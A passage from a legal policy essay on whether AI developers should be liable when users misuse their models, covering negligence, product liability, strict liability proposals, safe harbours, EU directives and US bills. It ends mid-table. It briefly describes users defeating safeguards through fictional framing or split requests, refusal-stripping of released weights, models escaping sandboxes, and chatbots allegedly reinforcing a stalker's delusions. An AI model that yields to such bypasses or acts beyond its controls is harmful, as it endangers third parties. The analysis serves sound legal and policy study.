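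The victim must then show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Her claim fails if the missing safeguard would not have stopped this user, or if he would have got the same help from another model or a search engine. OpenAI made a similar argument when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company. It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In misuse cases, the victim may be able to use the chat log to show what the user didn't know until the model told him.

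Finally, negligence law mainly compensates bodily injury and damage to property. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email has lost only money, and courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss. The nurse has suffered distress and humiliation, and many courts do not allow claims for these without some physical effect. Choi points out that the limits on claims for emotional harm have loosened somewhat and courts have made an exception to the rule on financial loss for data breaches. Without further exceptions, a negligence rule would protect people against AI-assisted violence much better than against fraud or fake images.

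### When a criminal's act breaks the chain of causation

Older courts often refused to hold a careless defendant responsible for what a criminal did next. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol in the street, and a man struck a match that set off an explosion. The court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless with the match, but not if he had caused the explosion on purpose, because the railway had no reason to expect a crime.

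Modern courts mostly ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law written for judges, a criminal act does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk cannot escape liability by pointing to the burglar's crime, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving the keys there careless.

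AI developers often supply the evidence that misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that companies' public warnings about serious misuse help to show that they could foresee it. The dispute is over how precisely they had to foresee it. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free speech group FIRE, Tone (2026) argues that the developer of a general model has little reason to expect an attack on one particular building. Choi, responding to a similar argument about unpredictable models, says that the precise manner of injury does not matter if the defendant should have foreseen harm of that general kind. Choi's approach suits negligence better, because the precautions at issue also address general kinds of misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse to build fake bank login pages without knowing which bank a fraudster will choose.

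A user who defeats the safeguards presents a harder case. He might tell the model that he is writing a novel, or split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. Developers can argue that such a person has hijacked the model, but Choi notes that courts have sometimes found hijackers reasonably foreseeable. The amount of effort he needed seems relevant. If one well-known sentence was enough, the developer had hardly any safeguard. If he spent weeks inventing a new method, the developer probably took reasonable care, in which case the claim fails without any argument about causation. The same method could support a claim by a later victim if it spread online and the developer did nothing about it for months.

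Choi thinks a developer can more easily argue that misuse was unforeseeable when a third party has retrained the model and it behaves quite differently from the original. But this depends on what the third party changed. The developer may not have expected someone to add a new dangerous ability, but a careful developer would consider, before releasing the weights, that someone might strip out the refusals and expose an ability the model already had.

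Holding the developer liable does not excuse the user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes criminal offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, alongside separate liability for developers. In a claim for damages, a jury may have to divide responsibility between a careless developer and a criminal user, and states differ on whether this can reduce the damages the developer owes. Where it can, the victim may never recover the user's share if the user has no money.

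### Negligent entrustment

One form of negligence, negligent entrustment, concerns a particular wrongdoer. A person is liable for it if he supplies something to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend.

*Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) shows how this can apply to a business. Janet Delana telephoned a Missouri gun shop, gave the staff her daughter's name and other identifying details, and begged them not to sell her a gun because she had a severe mental illness. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and within hours she shot and killed her father. A federal statute protects gun sellers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but it has an exception for negligent entrustment, and Missouri's Supreme Court let that claim proceed.

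Negligent entrustment is the closest match in negligence law to the *Inwood* rule about continuing to supply a known infringer. But entrustment depends on what the recipient is likely to do, so a warning can create liability before he has wronged anyone. The doctrine could help a woman who tells a developer that her former husband is using its model to plan an attack on her.

A suit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 has similar facts. A woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her, and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. She sued the next day, and her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain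 Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account closed and hand over the man's chat logs. Those logs and any earlier warnings could help show what OpenAI knew and when.

Entrustment would not reach far beyond such cases. Courts developed it for physical things such as cars and guns, and they would have to decide whether access to a hosted model is similar enough. An entrustment claim also depends on what the supplier knew about the recipient. Families of Sandy Hook victims lost their entrustment claim against the rifle's manufacturer in 2019 because it had sold the gun to a distributor and had no reason to think the distributor would misuse it. A developer that supplies a reputable deployer is in a similar position, and one that publishes its model's weights usually doesn't know who has downloaded them.

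### Design defects and safer alternatives

Victims can also claim that the model itself had a defective design. The term "strict liability", which lawyers often use for product liability, is misleading for these claims. The policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the 1998 version of the Restatement moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test, which is closer to negligence. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

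For an image service, the alternative might be the same service with a filter that blocks requests to undress people in uploaded photographs. The victim's expert could send the man's request to both versions, then send thousands of ordinary requests and count how many the filter wrongly blocks. A competitor's existing use of such a filter would be good evidence that it is practical. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, a woman is suing xAI for both design defect and negligence over a sexualised picture of her that another person made with its model Grok.

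An alternative is harder to specify for a language model. An engineer can often replace a weak bolt without changing the rest of the machine. Training a model to refuse more requests for malware may also make it less useful to people who repair security flaws, and the developer may not discover this until after the training. Claims about separate parts of the service, such as an output filter or a limit on new accounts, should be easier to prove than claims about the training.

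Some states also let a claimant show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raine family relies on this test. The test fits misuse poorly, because few consumers have a clear idea of how hard it should be to use a chatbot to harm someone else.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

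These design claims depend on a court accepting that a chatbot is a product and not a service or a collection of ideas. In *Garcia*, Conway treated the app as a product for claims that arose from its design, but not for those that arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She had also complained about design choices, saying that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that these alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

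Some of the authorities she discussed could help people who never used the product. Florida extends strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders, and in 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver, who claimed that the app had distracted the driver. Other decisions would make such suits harder. An appeals court held that the ideas in video games, films and websites were not products, in a suit by relatives of a gunman's victims who blamed those works for the killings.

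This distinction is awkward for victims of misuse. A fraudster usually wants the text itself, so a claim about the email the model wrote for him looks like a claim about content. The victim would do better to argue that the service let the fraudster open 50 accounts with one payment card, or that it had no system for detecting when the same scam message was generated thousands of times.

Conway also let claims proceed against Google as the maker of a component. A component's maker can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial role in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing services without which the app could not have existed. The claim would have failed if Google had only published ideas that Character Technologies used. On this approach, a developer that helps a deployer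 adapt its model would be more exposed to liability than one that only publishes a research paper.

The parties in *Garcia* settled, and the court dismissed the case in January 2026 without a trial or a ruling on appeal, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. Lawyers disagree about how much the case matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as part of a trend towards judging software by its function and design. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope or encourage enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

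Later decisions have not settled the issue. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media, so the plaintiffs won on negligence alone. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who had killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge was deciding only whether the case should wait for related state court proceedings.

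More rulings should follow. A California court has coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, most about harm to users, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Florida State University cases are closer to misuse, because the plaintiffs are victims of someone else's crime. OpenAI has asked the court there to rule that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

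### What counts as evidence of care

A developer accused of carelessness will want to show what precautions it took before release, such as testing. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a single week. If they can prove this, a jury could find the haste careless even if nobody at the company knew about the particular danger. This gives the reasonable care standard an advantage over a rule that makes developers liable only for dangers they know about, since a company under that rule might prefer not to look for them.

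Testing also creates evidence against a developer that ignores the results. Google's employees had researched the dangers of its earlier chatbot model, and Conway thought their reports could support an inference that Google actually knew the app was defective. A developer is safest if it tests and fixes the problems it finds, or records a good reason for leaving a problem unfixed.

Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will require before releasing a model. Breaking such a promise is not automatically negligent, but a company that promised a precaution is in an awkward position if it later argues that the precaution was unreasonable or too expensive. Lawyers may then advise the company to promise less. Courts can reduce this risk by comparing each developer with its competitors, so that a company gains little from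 having a vague framework or none.

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them helps a defendant but does not guarantee that the defendant will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

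Breach of a statute can be even stronger evidence of carelessness. In some states it is proof by itself, if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from that sort of harm. Conway let Garcia pursue such a claim under a Florida law against sexual exhibitions to children online. A law aimed at catastrophic cyberattacks would probably not help a pensioner who lost her savings. Voluntary government guidance may be too vague to help any plaintiff. Choi criticises the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American agency, because it lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves measures and thresholds to human judgment.

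### Objections and replies

Critics say that a negligence rule leaves developers unsure what care they owe. Jurors know that the attack happened, so the warning signs look clearer to them than they did to the engineers. The uncertainty is worse for software because, as Choi concedes, experts have argued for years about what counts as reasonable development practice, without much evidence that any approach is safer. Lawsuits may not clarify the standard quickly either, since most settle, as *Garcia* did.

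Choi suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. A developer that followed a recognised school of thought would not be liable just because a jury preferred another. This would reduce the problem of hindsight and still leave developers liable for practices that everyone agrees are unacceptable. But the industry would largely set its own standard. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's carelessness could weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. It seems better to treat custom as strong evidence and let courts depart from it in clear cases, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

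A related complaint is that judges and jurors cannot evaluate the design of a model with billions of parameters. Experts help them decide cases about aircraft and surgery, but those experts can usually explain why something failed, while experts on AI often cannot. Courts can judge a company's conduct more reliably, because a jury does not need to understand a model's internal workings to decide whether the company tested for an obvious misuse, read the results and responded to complaints.

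The objection about lawful speech is harder to answer. Tone begins with a case in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because the threat of liability would discourage people from writing about anything risky. Tone predicts that developers would react similarly by blocking whole subjects, such as medicine or household chemicals. A developer also cannot review every answer the way a newspaper can check each sentence before printing it.

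Courts have not yet decided how far the First Amendment protects chatbots. Conway said only that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the app's output was speech. A widow suing over the Florida State University shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Tone accepts that free speech does not protect someone who hears that a stranger plans to rob a particular bank and then coaches him through it. But he doubts that a developer with so many users could know enough about each conversation to be in that position.

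Supporters of a negligence standard can answer part of this objection by including the loss to lawful users in the burden of the precaution. A developer would not be careless for letting its model explain how bleach reacts with other cleaners, because many people need to know and the information is easy to find. It might be careless if the model helped a user who had named the person he wanted to poison. Juries will not always draw this line correctly, and a cautious developer may make its model refuse too much to avoid liability. A court can reduce these problems by ruling before trial that developers owe no duty of care when their models provide general information.

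Some critics think the rule requires too little of developers, because even a careful developer will sometimes fail to stop a misuse, and the victim then gets nothing from that developer. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate for agents that exceed their instructions if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The same problem arises for the nurse whose harasser got past the best available filter.

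## Setting the rule by statute: strict liability or protection for meeting a standard

Even a developer with the best available filter may spend years in court proving that the filter was good enough, and if the developer wins, the victim gets nothing from it. A legislature could address either problem in advance, by making developers pay for certain harms however careful they were, or by protecting developers that meet a set standard from being sued. Courts would then have much less need to judge how careful each developer had been.

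### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that developers should pay for harms regardless of fault. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he starts from externalities, meaning harms to people who are not party to any transaction with the developer. For example, when someone uses a model to defraud a pensioner, the developer does not bear the loss, but under strict liability it would have to compensate the pensioner.

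Weil thinks this deals directly with the main problem of frontier AI (the most capable models). *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replies to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil models his proposal on the existing strict liability for blasting and for keeping wild animals. The law treats blasting as abnormally dangerous because it is uncommon and can cause serious harm even when people do it carefully. Weil puts frontier AI development in the same category. Under strict liability, victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

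*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying strict liability to all AI harms but acknowledges its appeal, conceding that it is hard to say how a self-driving car could be negligent or to prove a defect in billions of inscrutable numbers. This difficulty matters less in cases of misuse, where the missing precaution, such as a filter that blocks requests to undress people in images, is often easy to name.

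### Harms too large to pay for

Strict liability does not work well for a harm so large that no developer could pay for it. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, the developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Weil calls such risks uninsurable and would make developers pay for them earlier, through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Courts would award them in "near miss" cases, where the same kind of risk led to a smaller harm that the developer can pay for.

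Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected cost of $10 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a smaller incident, in which a man uses the model to make a toxin and injures several people before the police stop him. For the developer to bear the $10 million in expectation, a court hearing the smaller case must award 100 times that amount, or $1 billion, on top of compensation for the injured.

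American courts would find this hard. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which excludes cases of ordinary negligence and, even more clearly, cases that rest on strict liability alone. They also have no precedent for basing the amount on harm that never happened. A statute could change both rules, but the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution seldom allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the victims' losses were $20 million, the award in the example would be 50 times that. The jury would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If it chose one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award would rise to $10 billion.

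In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that the method fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller warning incidents. He also does not think a laboratory can be held liable when its progress leads competitors to move faster and take less care.

Weil would also make insurance compulsory, with a requirement that rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center, which hosted a talk by him. Insurance makes it more likely that victims will be compensated and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's precautions before setting a premium. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) treats the insurance requirement as a matter for legislatures. He also suggests that they direct part of any punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and announce before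 the first disaster that strict liability and punitive damages will be available.

Insurers generally refuse to cover harm that a policyholder causes on purpose, so a fraudster's policy would not help his victims. The developer's policy could, because the developer did not intend the fraud. But compulsory insurance achieves little unless the developer is liable. According to the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), premiums stop tracking risk if safe harbours, gaps in the law or weak enforcement let companies avoid paying for the harm they cause. For example, if nobody can sue a developer over fake nudes, insuring it against such claims costs nothing, however many of these images its model makes.

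### When the harm depends on a stranger's choice

In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, November 2026), business law professor Deven Desai argues that existing doctrine might already support strict liability for AI. He relies on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English decision of 1868, which held that anyone who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does. Desai would apply this rule to a company that loses control of a model it meant to keep in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. He thinks companies' own admissions would help such claims, including the many pages on risk in Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public.

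One obstacle, he explains, is that an activity in common usage does not count as abnormally dangerous. He thinks lawyers could overcome this for a rogue model that most people cannot use. He also accepts that the standard might not restrain AI companies or compensate victims properly. His argument fits a model that escapes much better than one that someone misuses. No model escaped in the nurse's case, and the man who harassed her used an ordinary product that anyone could subscribe to.

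The current Restatement also requires that an abnormally dangerous activity be highly risky "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Blasting qualifies because rock can fly the wrong way when everyone is careful. A model that is dangerous only because some users decide to commit crimes would have difficulty meeting this test, since those users are not exercising reasonable care.

This reflects a more general objection to strict liability for misuse. A defect exists before the customer buys the product, and one design change protects every customer. Misuse begins with a stranger who wants to do harm and who will try something else when the developer improves its safeguards. That person could also have prevented the harm simply by choosing not to cause it. Critics say that holding the developer liable for that person's crime, whatever precautions it took, is like holding a chainsaw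 manufacturer liable for a murder.

Courts have disagreed about whether strict liability applies when a stranger deliberately causes the damage. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock two floors below. The judges declined to apply the *Rylands* rule to the building's owner, partly because the flood was a stranger's malicious act. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court still imposed strict liability on the companies responsible for the store, and did not regard such a crime as especially surprising.

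The thieves in Alaska broke in, whereas a developer supplies its model to the public willingly. A closer case is *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), brought by a grocery worker whom a robber had shot. Maryland's highest court held that makers of cheap, easily hidden handguns could be strictly liable to people shot with them in crimes, because such guns had little use except in crime. The state legislature overturned the rule three years later. The court's rule resembled the part of the intent rule that covers products tailored to a wrong, and would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot.

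Supporters of strict liability reply to the chainsaw comparison that the developer can try to recover what it pays from the user, so it ends up bearing the loss only when he has disappeared or has no money. Someone innocent must then bear it, they argue, and a company, unlike a victim, can spread the cost over millions of subscriptions. This seems right for rare and severe harms that far exceed what any one person could pay. It is less convincing for a crude scam message that the fraudster could have written himself in ten minutes. A statute would therefore have to specify how much the model must have contributed to the harm. Courts would again have to judge each case on its facts, although they would not have to decide whether the developer was at fault.

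### A model bill for catastrophes

A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by limiting strict liability to extreme harm. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, drafted such a bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so nobody would need to argue about common usage. The bill covers companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

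Developers would be strictly liable for harm that passes any of four thresholds:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and that developer could then claim a share from the others. Deployers, cloud providers and users would not be liable under the bill, although other laws would still apply to them. A developer could not use its contracts to pass the cost to a deployer.

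The draft is less clear about misuse. It rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but has no similar clause about criminal users. A developer could therefore argue that a terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. The clause on open-weight models is broader. It would make the developer liable, for five years after release, for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the weights or of any model derived from them. This seems to include an attack by someone who downloaded the model and removed its refusals.

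The thresholds produce some odd results. Deaths count cumulatively across all of a developer's models over 12 months. If separate killings qualify, a developer whose models had caused 99 deaths in a year would not be strictly liable for any of them, but one more death would make it strictly liable to every family. The bill would not help the nurse or the pensioner, who would need narrower statutes, such as Minnesota's law on sexual deepfakes.

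In a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) instead bases liability on defects. The bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider how adequate its controls, security and testing before release were. This is better for careful developers, but it brings back much of the inquiry that strict liability was meant to avoid.

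### The bargain in section 512

Congress took the opposite approach to copyright in 1998. Internet companies did not know how far they could be liable for what their users copied, so the Digital Millennium Copyright Act offered them protection if they took certain steps. The terms are in section 512 of the copyright statute.

To qualify, a company must adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, tell its users about it and reasonably implement it. A company that hosts users' files must also name an agent to receive notices of infringement. In a valid notice, the complainant identifies the copyrighted work and the infringing file, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The host must remove the file promptly after receiving a valid notice. If the user objects, the host generally puts the file back after 10 to 14 business days unless the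 copyright owner sues.

A host also loses protection if it ignores known or apparent infringement, or if it profits directly from infringement it can control. But to keep its protection under Section 512, a host does not have to monitor its service for infringement.

An internet provider such as Cox carries data without storing it, so it has no files to take down. Its main obligation is to carry out a policy on repeat infringers. A court had ruled in an earlier case that Cox did not do this properly, so Cox had no safe harbour for the period at issue in its dispute with the record companies.

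Section 512 does not cover trademarks, so eBay had to rely on the *Inwood* test, even though its system for removing fakes was much like the one the section describes. The section also does not fit most AI misuse, because the user keeps a copy of whatever the model made. A safe harbour for developers would need to reward earlier precautions, such as testing, filtering and monitoring. The right precautions change quickly, so they are hard to write into a statute.

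### Ball's private certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private organisations each publish safety and security standards for AI developers. A government commission would license several of these organisations after checking their technical and legal competence and their independence from the industry. A developer could choose one organisation, apply to it for certification and accept an annual audit. While certified, the developer would be protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.

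Ball bases this partly on how the law treats other technologies that a whole economy depends on. People defrauded over the telephone, for example, cannot sue the telephone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and sells the water. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the apes then do with that intelligence. He argues that because all human action involves intelligence, it is hard to name a misuse that its supplier could not foresee.

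The spring analogy is a good argument against holding developers liable for every use of a model, but few people propose that. A developer that hosts its model can also refuse an individual customer's request, whereas the seller in the analogy cannot take back the intelligence a customer has gained.

Ball's practical complaints about lawsuits are stronger. He writes that victims receive only about half of the money from tort cases, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine manufacturers, day-care centres and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it. Lawyers also tend to pursue the richest defendant. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest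 company to sue, whatever its part in the harm.

The proposed protection has several limits:

- It covers misuse by others, not harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model that escapes during internal testing and defrauds people.
- It covers tort claims, not claims under statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights laws.
- A developer loses it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
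- The certifier can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.

Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once, which would give each developer a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to use a penalty that also harms companies that did nothing wrong. Certifiers would also have few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different plan for private assessors, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A certifier that depends on two or three of them for its income will find it hard to fail one. The Institute suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent.

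Ball also offers weaker versions of the safe harbour. It might apply in full only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, a certified developer would have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care. Or the presumption could replace the safe harbour for every claim, although Ball expects some developers would then not join the scheme.

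Suppose that, in the nurse's case, a certified developer had carelessly released an update that disabled its filter for a week, and the man made the picture during that week. Under the full safe harbour, the nurse would have no tort claim against the developer unless the mistake amounted to gross negligence. With a rebuttable presumption, she could still win by proving that a reasonable developer would have tested the update. The presumption seems fairer to victims. It still rewards certification, since a developer that followed the standards would win most cases, but it does not protect one that failed to do what it had promised.

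### Whether there is enough liability to escape

The value of a safe harbour depends on how much liability it removes. The record companies relied on this point in *Cox*, arguing that Congress would not have protected internet providers that terminate repeat infringers unless providers that kept serving them could be liable. Justice Thomas, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, replied that section 512 creates defences and does not make anyone liable. He also cited a clause stating that failure to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a provider's defence that its conduct was lawful.

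That is a reasonable reading of the text, but it leaves providers with little reason to meet the conditions. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete, and Cox's own lawyer had agreed at the hearing that the protection would do nothing in future under the rule Cox wanted. A provider can still be liable if it encourages infringement or tailors its service to it. But Sotomayor pointed out that the safe harbour is not meant for such a provider, which could hardly claim to have reasonably implemented a policy against infringement.

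She may have overstated this a little. *Cox* did not change vicarious liability, so a company that controls its service and profits directly from infringement can still be held liable. Some judges have read the decision narrowly, and a cautious company may keep its policy in case others do. Even so, section 512 now gives an internet provider much less reason to act on a notice than it did before March 2026.

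Ball's proposal could fail in the same way. Suppose certification costs a developer $20 million a year in audits and extra safeguards. If the developer expects to pay $60 million a year in claims over misuse, it will join. If courts adopted an intent rule and the expected claims fell to $2 million, the main remaining benefit would be reputation. Ball expects certification to help developers sell to businesses in regulated industries, but those customers may care more about accurate answers and data security than about preventing fake pictures of strangers.

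For now, developers face more liability than internet providers do, so they have a stronger incentive to meet a standard in exchange for protection. Ball thinks some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to them already, and a negligence claim over physical injury does not depend on *Cox*. The incentive is much weaker for fraud and fake images, because victims often can't recover anything under negligence law. A certifier could still require safeguards against both, but the threat of lawsuits would give developers little reason to accept them.

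Weil's and Ball's proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to. Strict liability for uncertified developers would make a certificate far more valuable. Certification could limit liability to negligence instead of removing it, so victims could still sue careless developers and insurers would still have a risk to price.

### The European directives

The European Union already has strict liability for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can presume a defect in some circumstances, for example if the company fails to disclose evidence when ordered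 to.

Under Article 13, misuse by a third party does not reduce a company's liability, even if it contributed to the damage. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, mention a third party who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. But the product must still be defective. When deciding this, courts have to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals extend to some kinds of misuse, such as lapses of concentration by people operating machinery and the behaviour of children. They do not address whether giving competent help to a criminal makes a model defective.

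The directive also excludes many of the losses that misuse causes. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy alone. The pensioner could not use it to recover her savings. The nurse could claim only if she suffered medically recognised psychological harm and proved a defect. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably protect a hobbyist who shares an altered model, but not necessarily a company that releases weights to promote its paid services.

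A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some other claims easier. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would still have required fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. Its recitals excluded harm a person caused when the AI system had only provided information or advice, so it would not have applied to many cases of misuse. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation and includes an interview with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

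### Bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious current federal proposal in the United States. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. The bill would impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Civil penalties usually go to the government, not to victims. But the discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

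That wording fits an agent that hacks into a stranger's computer on its own initiative. It less clearly covers a model that does exactly what a fraudster asks, because much depends on whether the user's intention counts or only the developer's. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, raises a similar doubt. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described it as a way to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. On the same day, 7 October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

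On 30 September, a bipartisan group of senators called for both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents. A statute that treated rogue agents and human misuse alike could leave courts unsure how much a user's crime excuses the developer.

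Hashim and colleagues report that two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations, which are similar to Ball's certifiers. The Institute for Law & AI describes another federal draft, known as GAAIA, that would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, in charge of a similar system of audits. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under Ball's proposal, developers would join voluntarily in return for protection.

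Proposals to protect developers have had less success. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which VentureBeat (2025) called the first stand-alone bill to offer developers a liability shield in exchange for transparency about their models. The bill mainly covered errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work for clients, so it would have done little for a developer sued over a fraudster's misuse of its model. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected liability exemptions for AI laboratories, telling a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

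At least one frontier developer has accepted part of this. Its blueprint for federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed in June 2026, included liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The institute called this the hardest part to define, because the blueprint stated it as a single principle and left policymakers to turn it into a workable standard.

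## What developers can know and prevent, compared with marketplaces

Each position assumes something about what developers can know or prevent. A rule that holds developers responsible only for misuse they know about does little for victims if developers rarely find out who is misusing their models. If responsibility depends instead on control, the rule is unfair to a developer that cannot stop the misuse. Developers' ability to detect and stop misuse varies widely, mostly according to whose computers the model runs on.

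### Who sees what

| Company | What it sees | Whom it can identify | What it can block beforehand | What it can undo afterwards |
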